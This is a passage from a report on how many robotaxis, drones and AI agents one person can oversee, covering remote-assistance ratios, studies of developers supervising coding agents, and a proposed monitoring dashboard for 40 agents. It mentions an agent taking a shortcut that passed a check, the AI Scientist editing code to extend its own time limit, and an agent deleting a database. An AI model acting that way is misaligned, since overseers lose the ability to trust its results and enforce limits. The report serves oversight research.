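| 30 seconds | 84 | 4 miles |
| 2 minutes | 21 | 16 miles |

Requests could thus be fairly frequent if they were short. The true rate is probably well below these limits, because demand has peaks and some of the 70 agents belong to a team that handles collisions and other emergencies. Still, the ratio shows that a car takes up less than 2.5% of one person's time on average. While an agent helps one car, nobody needs to watch the other 42. In fan-out terms, neglect time is long compared with interaction time.

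Pooling the agents also helps. If requests arrive at random and any agent can answer any of them, fewer than 1% of requests will come when all 70 agents are busy, even if each agent is busy 70% of the time. An agent who served 43 cars alone would be busy for roughly 70% of new requests. Pooling helps less when many cars need help at once. If a power cut turned off a city's traffic lights and 300 cars requested help together, 70 free agents who took 30 seconds per request would reach the last cars after two minutes.

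A two-minute wait is tolerable only if the car can stay safe in the meantime. Aurora's trucks are supposed to stay safe even if nobody answers, for example by pulling off the motorway. Motional's cars usually stop before requesting help, and if remote staff cannot solve the problem, the company may send someone to the car. Zoox reverses the queueing calculation and adjusts the number of vehicles to suit the staff. It monitors how busy its remote staff are and takes robotaxis out of service when the staff have too much to do.

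The fallback for slow answers may not protect against wrong ones. All seven companies claimed that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, disputes this by citing a case that federal investigators examined. In that case, a Waymo car relied on incorrect information from an agent and illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended. An agent who spends a few seconds on each unfamiliar scene has little time to notice such a mistake.

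Other ratios are hard to compare with Waymo's because remote safety operators may have to watch cars continuously, which Waymo's agents do not. Chinese regulators long required roughly one remote safety operator for every three cars, according to Human Progress, but have since relaxed the rule. *特斯拉，是Robotaxi的救星吗？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, reports that Pony.ai, a Chinese robotaxi company, went from 20 cars per remote safety operator to 30. The article describes the change as a cost saving that helped Pony.ai break even on each car in two cities, so the new ratio may reflect the company's finances as well as how many cars its staff could handle.

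The United States has no federal standard for remote assistance of driverless cars, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. Each company therefore chooses its own ratio of cars to remote assistants.

### Delivery drones and robot swarms

US aviation rules are stricter about drones. Part 107, the existing rule for small drones, lets one person fly only one at a time unless the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) waives the limit. A proposed rule, Part 108, would cover routine flights beyond the operator's sight, including deliveries. The FAA would decide case by case whether to approve plans to fly several drones at once, according to FLYING's *Breaking Down the BVLOS Drone Proposal*.

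The proposal also creates the role of flight coordinator, who has "tactical oversight" of the aircraft. Pilot Institute's *Part 108 Explained* likens this role to that of a traditional pilot in command. The number of drones per person would therefore depend on the operation. Harrison (2026) reports in *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review* that the FAA sent the final rule for government review on 10 July 2026. Ryan (2026) reports in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* that it was still under review on 3 December, four days before its deadline.

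Field trials have put one person in charge of far more machines. The US military research agency DARPA ran exercises at army training sites built to resemble towns, where one person directed a mixed swarm of ground robots and drones. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023), in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, used these exercises to study whether the work would overload that person. A separate project, described in *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), set out to test one operator with more than 150 vehicles.

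Adams explains in engineers.scot's *Swarm of more than 100 drones controlled by one person* (2024) that the commanders chose a "play", much as a quarterback does in American football, and could make small adjustments to it. They did not steer each robot. Suppose choosing a play takes two minutes and a group of robots then carries it out for ten. The fan-out formula gives 10/2 + 1 = 6 groups. With 20 robots in each group, one commander would direct 120 robots while attending to only six groups.

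Commanders reported their workload, stress and fatigue every ten minutes, and researchers also took physiological measurements in the final exercise, which involved more than 100 vehicles. Adams says in Mobility Engineering Tech's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles* that estimated workload frequently crossed the overload threshold, but only for a few minutes at a time, and that the commander completed the missions. IEEE Spectrum, covering a related paper, reports overload 3% of the time in one especially hard exercise lasting several days. Over eight hours, 3% is about 14 minutes, or four or five three-minute spells, so the two accounts may be compatible.

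Low workload is weak evidence that a commander would notice a fault, because a robot that strays unnoticed adds nothing to anyone's workload. Completing the mission is also a lenient test, because a swarm may succeed even if several robots fail. In Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds*, Adams connects the work to delivery drones and argues that large-scale delivery will depend on one person being responsible for many aircraft. But delivery drones have separate destinations, and each can hurt someone if it falls. A play for 20 robots with a shared goal doesn't help an operator decide what to do about one drone losing power over a school.

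### Which failures get counted

Managers tend to give people more streams when those streams rarely need attention, which can make a high ratio look safer than it is. Suppose each guard in one control room watches 40 quiet cameras and misses 2 of 10 incidents a month, while each guard in another room watches 10 busy cameras and misses 10 of 100. The guards with more cameras miss a fifth as many incidents, but their miss rate is twice as high. A visitor who saw only the number of misses might conclude that extra cameras do no harm.

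If an operation assigns many streams to each supervisor and has an obvious disaster, it is likely to change that ratio or close. A survey of current practice will therefore find mostly ratios that have not yet led to obvious failures. Organisations are also more likely to publicise successes. The Cleveland Clinic's account of its own unit, for example, appeared on a site that promotes its work.

All seven robotaxi companies that Markey questioned refused to tell him how often remote staff help their vehicles. Waymo gave its number of agents and fleet size in its letter but treats operator-to-vehicle ratios as confidential. Waymo and May Mobility also declined to describe crashes or near misses that remote assistance had contributed to, while Motional wrote that it had had none. The companies argue that such details would help competitors. Although Markey is arguing for federal rules, the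 refusals are in the companies' own letters.

Serious crashes are at least hard to overlook. By Waymo's own comparison, its cars had 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse in their first 127 million driverless miles than human drivers in the same areas. This figure measures the cars and the staff together, so good driving by the cars could produce it even if agents often gave poor advice.

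Requests for help are a biased record of the difficulties cars encounter, because a car sends one only when it detects a problem. A car that misreads a road sign with high confidence sends no request. Tesla's remote staff work through a queue of these requests, and the company audits a selection of their sessions each week. The audits can catch bad advice, but they miss cases in which a car should have requested help and did not. To find those, reviewers would have to sample ordinary driving in which the car sent no request.

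## People supervising several AI agents

Robotaxi staff can answer a request in seconds and move on to another car, but a developer who runs several coding agents also has to divide the work between them, keep them out of one another's files and judge what they produce. Long and colleagues also asked the 14 developers they interviewed in June 2026 how they do this.

Eight of the 14 developers usually ran three sessions at once, and most ran between two and four. One had handed small, separate issues to 20 sessions in the cloud, but the most any of the others had run at once was eight. Long and colleagues invited people with extensive experience of running more than two sessions in parallel, so typical developers probably run fewer.

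The developers usually started another agent to fill the time they spent waiting for the first, and with enough agents they no longer had to wait. One developer who ran five or six at a time was "pretty much always answering questions from the machine" or redirecting it. In the queueing example, an overseer with five or six agents is busy 72% to 81% of the time, not counting the planning and note-keeping that these developers also did.

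Eleven of the 14 developers divided the work so that no two agents would touch the same files. Two kept each agent in a separate project, and one let the agents' work overlap and resolved the conflicts afterwards. Another developer had found that reconciling agents' overlapping changes took longer than doing the tasks one after another.

Ten of the developers arranged their screens so that they could see every session at a glance, and the other four gave each agent a full screen. Both groups often missed updates when they turned away. They were most likely to miss errors and requests for clarification, which needed an immediate response, and they sometimes returned to an agent to find that it had been waiting for an answer.

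### Supervision before and after the agent runs

Supervising agents involves more than watching them. In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) observed 19 developers with at least three years' experience. Each developer spent about 40 minutes on a task from their own project, using their usual agents, and then drew a diagram of how they supervised the agents.

Thomas Sheridan's older account of supervisory control has five stages: planning, teaching, monitoring, intervening and learning. Park and colleagues needed seven to describe what the developers did: planning, monitoring, waiting, reviewing, teaching, fixing code by hand and updating assets. Updating assets means turning guidance that a developer keeps repeating into something reusable, such as a file of instructions for later agents. Work on such a file can lengthen the neglect time of every agent that reads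 it.

Park and colleagues then used the seven stages to analyse developers' discussions on Reddit. They found that people concentrated their effort on planning and handed some of the supervision to other agents. The study did not measure which stage catches the most errors, but its findings suggest that a screen showing only what agents are doing now would support a small part of the job.

*Understanding Human–Multi-Agent Team Formation for Creative Work* (Lim, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found that participants first tried to let teams of agents run autonomously but ended up directing the agents themselves.

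Long and colleagues cite a six-week deployment by Kitano and colleagues in which three research agents, working at the same time, produced more information than users could manage. The researchers therefore sorted the agents' records into categories to make them easier to understand.

### An experiment with and without a supervision tool

Long and colleagues built ParallelPilot to address the problems developers had described. It has three parts. A planner looks for tasks that depend on one another or change the same files, and proposes which agent should do what and in which order. A logger records each session and summarises it. The dashboard of coloured cards alerts the developer when an agent needs help. When an agent reports that it has finished, its card moves to the "Done" column only after the developer confirms the result.

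In August 2026, 16 developers each worked on two small software projects, one with ParallelPilot and one without it. They had 20 minutes per project to complete up to six tickets (short descriptions of a change to make). Without ParallelPilot, they could still open several sessions, plan with the coding assistant and keep notes. Long and colleagues varied which condition came first and which project was used in each. Nearly all the developers described themselves as beginners or only somewhat experienced at running agents in parallel.

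| Average per participant, unless stated | Without ParallelPilot | With ParallelPilot |
|---|---:|---:|
| Tickets finished, out of six | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Tickets finished per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 |
| Participants who finished all six | 8 of 16 | 14 of 16 |
| Most agents running at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| Noticing when agents finished or needed help (1–7) | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| Mental effort of tracking agents (1–7) | 4.63 | 2.75 |
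| Success in redirecting agents (1–7) | 3.94 | 4.13 |
| Feeling of control (1–7) | 3.94 | 4.31 |

Participants finished 63% more tickets per minute but only 36% more tickets in total, partly because those who finished all six had nothing left to do. Their ratings of success and control did not rise significantly, although 16 people may be too few to detect a modest improvement.

The increase in peak agents is weak evidence of how many agents people could supervise with such a tool. The planner proposed three agents by default, so some participants may have just accepted its suggestion. The tickets also allowed no more than four agents to work at once without a conflict or a wait, because in each project two tickets changed the same file, one depended on another, and two were independent.

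The dashboard may not have caused the extra throughput either, because participants used all three parts together. Participants whose ratings of planning and coordination improved more also tended to gain more in tickets per minute, with a correlation of 0.62. Improvements in ratings of monitoring had no significant correlation with throughput. These correlations come from only 16 people, but they raise the possibility that the planner produced most of the extra throughput by preventing conflicts, while the dashboard mainly made supervision less tiring.

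The experiment did not test whether people caught errors. Participants did not have to review code or merge changes in either condition, and the researchers checked only that each reported completion matched a change in the code. A ticket with a subtle bug could therefore count as finished. Long and colleagues cite research showing that developers often miss harmful changes made by coding agents. When asked which condition made the agents' output easier to verify, nine participants saw no difference, four chose ParallelPilot and three chose working without it.

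A tool that saves people the effort of tracking agents can also leave them less prepared to correct one. Some participants thought ParallelPilot had weakened their grasp of the code. Without it, they had to work out what each agent was doing every time they switched sessions, and two said this strengthened their memory of the work. Another said ParallelPilot made them less likely to ask follow-up questions or inspect an agent's work closely. In the experiment with simulated robots, people who had warnings likewise stopped watching the map.

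### Finding errors in an agent's work

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), from the University of Washington and Microsoft, directly measured how well people find errors. The study began with 12 technology workers who used Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser. Each person ran three tasks at the same time: ordering a pizza, collecting recipes, and comparing the price of annual aquarium passes with that of daily tickets.

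Among attempts that ended without a technical fault or running out of time, one of nine pizza orders, five of ten recipe lists and ten of 12 price comparisons were wrong. In six of the comparisons, the agent could not find the children's price and estimated it. Only three of the six participants noticed, and none of the three got the right answer. In the incorrect pizza order, the participant read in the agent's log that the cart held three items and believed it, but the cart held only two.

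The researchers chose tasks that sometimes cause errors, so the rates do not describe ordinary use. However, the participants knew they were testing an unfamiliar system, which should have made them more careful than someone who has used it for months.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then tested three kinds of summary on 12 people, eight of whom had taken part before. The first was a flowchart of the agent's steps. The second was a short text justifying the answer, with links to screenshots. The third listed what a correct answer required, whether the agent had met each requirement, and what it had assumed, such as that the family in the aquarium task wanted no guest passes. Participants judged finished answers and could say that they had too little information, which counted as correct where that was a fair conclusion.

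| Summary | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 | 11 of 12 | 6.5 min |
| Text with links | 12 of 23 | 10 of 12 | 6.5 min |
| Requirements and assumptions | 15 of 23 | 12 of 12 | 8.7 min |

People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart draws attention to the process, so it can make a mistake within one step harder to suspect. A list of assumptions shows choices that the agent made without asking. But the researchers used different tasks for each type of summary and wrote the summaries by hand. Summaries written by software could leave out the assumption that was wrong.

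The final study, again with 12 people, tested a new interface built around requirements and assumptions. Participants found errors faster than with the original display, by 0.65 standard deviations. Their accuracy differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which is too small to mean much in a group of 12. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right, by 0.85 standard deviations. An interface can therefore speed up review while making people less likely to recheck the answers they got wrong.

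An agent can also reach an acceptable answer by a faulty method. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) followed a computational biology laboratory where researchers test coding agents on ordinary scientific tasks. One agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off, by averaging each fly's speed and then averaging across the flies. Instead, it used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at about the average speed, so the result fell within the accepted range and the agent would have passed. The researchers found the shortcut only when they examined the agent's method.

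They ran the agents and then went through the outputs, logs and failures, rather than watching continuously. Reviewing that material takes time even for simple questions. Passi and Singh describe a system of five agents that exchanged 90 messages, or 7,230 words, to answer one question about the birthplaces of US presidents. Reading those messages once takes about half an hour at 238 words a minute, the average reading speed that Long and colleagues use.

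For some tasks, an expert can choose a picture that reveals problems much faster. In another task at the same laboratory, an agent had to label when a walking fly's leg was on the ground and when in the air. The lead researcher first looked at a plot of the left and right front legs. A walking fly alternates them, so if the two lines don't rise and fall in turn, something has gone wrong. Passi and Singh argue that displays should show cues like this one, which a person can act on, rather than everything an agent does.

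The same task also shows how such a plot can miss an error. Python numbers video frames from zero and MATLAB numbers them from one. If an agent passes data between them without correcting for the difference, it attaches every label to the wrong frame. The legs still alternate in the plot, and the code runs without an error. A test with a few hand-labelled frames could reveal the shift, but looking longer at the plot probably would not.

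The laboratory's scientists also debated how much guidance to give agents beforehand. In one small trial, an agent did slightly worse with a brief prompt than with a detailed one, but the detailed prompt led it to produce more text, which raised the cost. The scientists worried that very detailed instructions would do most of the work the agents were being tested on. An overseer has a different reason to keep instructions short, because writing them takes time that could go to other agents. Passi and Singh did not measure how many later corrections a detailed prompt saves, which an overseer would need to know to decide whether to write one.

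### Mental fatigue at work

The experiments lasted an hour or two, so they show little about how supervising agents affects people over months. Bedard, Kropp and colleagues (2026) offer some evidence in *When Using AI Leads to “Brain Fry”*, which reports a Boston Consulting Group (BCG) survey of 1,488 full-time US workers at large companies. They define "AI brain fry" as mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI tools beyond one's cognitive capacity, and associate it with intensive oversight and the extra work that AI brings.

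Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026) reports that 14% of the AI users said they had experienced this fatigue, and that people who used several tools or oversaw several agents were most at risk. Allwork.Space reports that those with the fatigue made 11% more minor errors and 39% more major errors than other users. According to Search Engine Journal, productivity stopped rising at three tools.

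The workers reported their own errors. Tired people may remember more of their mistakes or judge them more harshly, and nobody knows how many errors went unnoticed in either group. The comparison also depends on a fairly small group, because 14% of the 1,488 people would be only about 208 even if all of them used AI.

The survey, conducted in January 2026, also cannot show that overseeing AI causes fatigue or errors. Having too much work may lead people both to use more AI tools and to make more mistakes. Demanding jobs may also involve both more agents and more fatigue. A company could test for a causal effect by randomly assigning staff to supervise two or four agents for several weeks and independently checking their work. A limit of three tools does not imply a limit of three agents either, since one tool can run many agents and someone can use three tools without supervising anything.

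### From a handful of agents to a fleet

The people in these studies supervised about three agents each, while AI laboratories in 2026 sometimes run more than a thousand at once. If each of 1,000 agents worked for 20 minutes and then needed four minutes of a person's attention, the laboratory would need about 240 people on duty so that each person was busy no more than 70% of the time. With the same limit, one person supervising all 1,000 could give each agent about 2.5 seconds an hour.

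Agents in a fleet can also interfere with one another in far more ways. Three agents form three pairs, but 1,000 form nearly half a million. A person can plan three tasks that do not overlap, as Long and colleagues' participants did. At the larger scale, software has to prevent conflicts between agents and choose the few actions a person sees, so people depend on the software being right even more than someone overseeing a dozen agents does.

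European law does not limit how many AI agents one person may supervise. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, detect unexpected behaviour and interpret its output. They must also be able to override it or bring it to a safe stop with a button or similar control. The design must help them stay aware of their tendency to rely on the system too much. High-risk uses include hiring and credit scoring, but the article would not normally cover an agent that writes ordinary software.

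The requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that came into force in July postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already come under EU safety rules. An organisation could provide every control that Article 14 mentions and still give one person too many systems to use those controls properly. Passi and Singh point out that a pause button does not help someone who cannot tell what the agent has done or when to pause it.

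### An interface for 40 agents

A proposal on an AI safety forum would give people a colour-coded view of many AIs at once. None of the studies of AI agents described here tested such a view, but their results and the evidence from control rooms and charts make it possible to design one. Suppose one person oversees 40 coding agents. As in the earlier example, the agents together take 2,000 actions an hour, one of which is a real problem, and an automated monitor gives every action a risk score.

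The overseer's time sets the first limit. To stay below 70% utilisation, the overseer can spend 42 minutes of each hour on the agents. At the strictest alert threshold in the earlier example, checking alerts takes eight minutes. Two three-minute checks on agents that have raised no alert take another six. The remaining 28 minutes allow seven four-minute interactions, so each agent can ask for help only about once every 5.7 hours. Under the same limit, one person could supervise only four of the agents in the queueing example, however good the screen.

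The table shows how much evidence supports each part of the design. "Tested" means that people used that part with AI agents, not that it helped them catch more errors.

| Part | Design | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Rows | One per agent, in a fixed order, grouped by shared files | Inferred from other fields |
| Status | A symbol for running, needing help, reported finished or accepted | Tested on AI agents, as part of a larger tool |
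| Colour | Highest risk score in each cell, on a fixed scale from white to dark red | Inferred from other fields |
| Slow change | A dot when an agent's average score stays above its usual level for an hour | Untested |
| Bins | Five minutes each, covering eight hours | Untested |
| Missing data | Grey stripes, with an alert after ten minutes | Untested |
| Recent changes | A list of rows that have changed since the overseer last looked | Inferred from other fields |
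| Evidence | Requirements and assumptions, linked to the agent's log | Tested on AI agents; faster, but no clear gain in accuracy |
| Independent checks | Test results and lists of changed files that agents cannot edit | Untested |
| Agents without alerts | Random checks, with some planted faults | Inferred from other fields |
| Workload limit | No new agents while the overseer is busy more than 70% of the time | Inferred from other fields |
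| Automatic stops | No irreversible action without approval; restricted permissions when data are missing | Untested |

Forty rows, each 24 pixels high, take up 960 pixels and leave room on an ordinary screen for narrow gaps between groups. In the chart experiments, readers judged line charts 24 pixels high about as accurately as taller ones, so the overseer could switch a row from colours to a line to see exactly how its score had changed. Grouping agents by shared files is less certain to help, because the camera experiments found only a small benefit from grouping and did not test groups of this kind.

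An agent can be waiting for an answer without doing anything risky, so status needs its own symbol. "Reported finished" and "accepted" also need different symbols, as in ParallelPilot. The colour then shows only how risky the automated monitor judged the agent's actions to be. Its lightness indicates the level of risk, so the scale also works for colour-blind overseers.

If each cell covers five minutes, a row covering eight hours has 96 cells. At 15 pixels per cell, the row takes up 1,440 pixels, which leaves 480 for names and symbols on a screen 1,920 pixels wide. An agent takes about four actions in five minutes, so showing only the highest score in each cell hides few other scores. If the darkest shade starts at the strictest alert threshold, about 22 of the 3,840 cells will be dark after eight hours, and five or six of those will be real problems. At the middle threshold, as many as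 167 could be dark, mostly because of false alarms.

A white cell should mean that the automated monitor scored the agent's actions in that period and found nothing suspicious. If the agent was switched off on purpose, its cells can stay blank with a thin outline. Grey stripes would mean that the agent should have been running but no scores arrived, because either its log stopped or the monitor failed. An hour without data may be more worrying than an hour with a moderate score, so after ten minutes without scores the row joins the list of agents that need attention. Ten minutes is a guess, and a team could shorten the delay for agents with dangerous permissions.

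Selecting a dark cell should open the action that caused the colour, with the agent's instructions and the files it changed. Below that, the screen can list the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, each linked to the relevant line in the log. Passi and Singh recommend a similar link from each part of an agent's output to the steps behind it. The overseer should not routinely have to read complete logs. Long and colleagues cite a report by Anthropic, which makes Claude, that one user request leads to about 3,200 words of output. If each of the 40 agents handled one such request an hour, reading one hour's output would take nine hours.

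The independent checks are meant to catch problems that the automated monitor does not score. If software keeps its own record of which files each agent may change, it can flag an edit in the wrong project even when the command looks harmless. The blogger's simple alarm did something like this and found no real faults in a week, so a useful version would need a record of what each agent's task allowed. It would still miss a case like the fruit-fly shortcut, in which the agent edited a file it was allowed to change but used the wrong method.

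An overseer who made two checks an hour, taking the 40 agents in turn, would reach each one every 20 hours. A lasting fault that raised no alert would then go unseen for ten hours on average, even if every check revealed it. The software should therefore select agents with access to important data more often. It can plant the test faults in copies of the agents' logs so that no real work is at risk.

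If the overseer is busy for more than 70% of an hour, the system should start no new tasks and let existing ones finish. This is better than telling the overseer to work faster, which would only shorten the checks. Zoox similarly takes robotaxis out of service to relieve its remote staff.

For cases like the nine-second database deletion, the system needs limits set in advance. An agent should have to wait for approval before it deletes data, changes permissions or sends anything outside the organisation. The agent must also be unable to change these limits. Passi and Singh report that the AI Scientist, a research agent from Sakana AI, exceeded a time limit during testing and tried to edit the code to extend the limit.

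Stopping all 40 agents at once can cause long delays when they restart. If the logging service fails, every row turns grey, and if each agent then needs four minutes of attention before it restarts, the last one waits more than two and a half hours. The system could instead let agents keep reading files and working in separate copies of the code, while blocking anything that affects shared data. When the logs return, it can restart agents a few at a time, starting with those that others depend on. For a suspected attack or a fault spreading between agents, the overseer still needs one button that halts them all and saves the state of each agent's work.

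Researchers could compare this interface with a plain alert list by planting the same faults in both and counting hits and false alarms. They would need about 150 faults for each display to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the hit rate from 60% to 75%. Fifteen people could each face ten faults in a short session, but faults would then be much more common than at work. At one fault an hour, each display would need about 19 eight-hour shifts, and rather more if overseers varied widely in skill.
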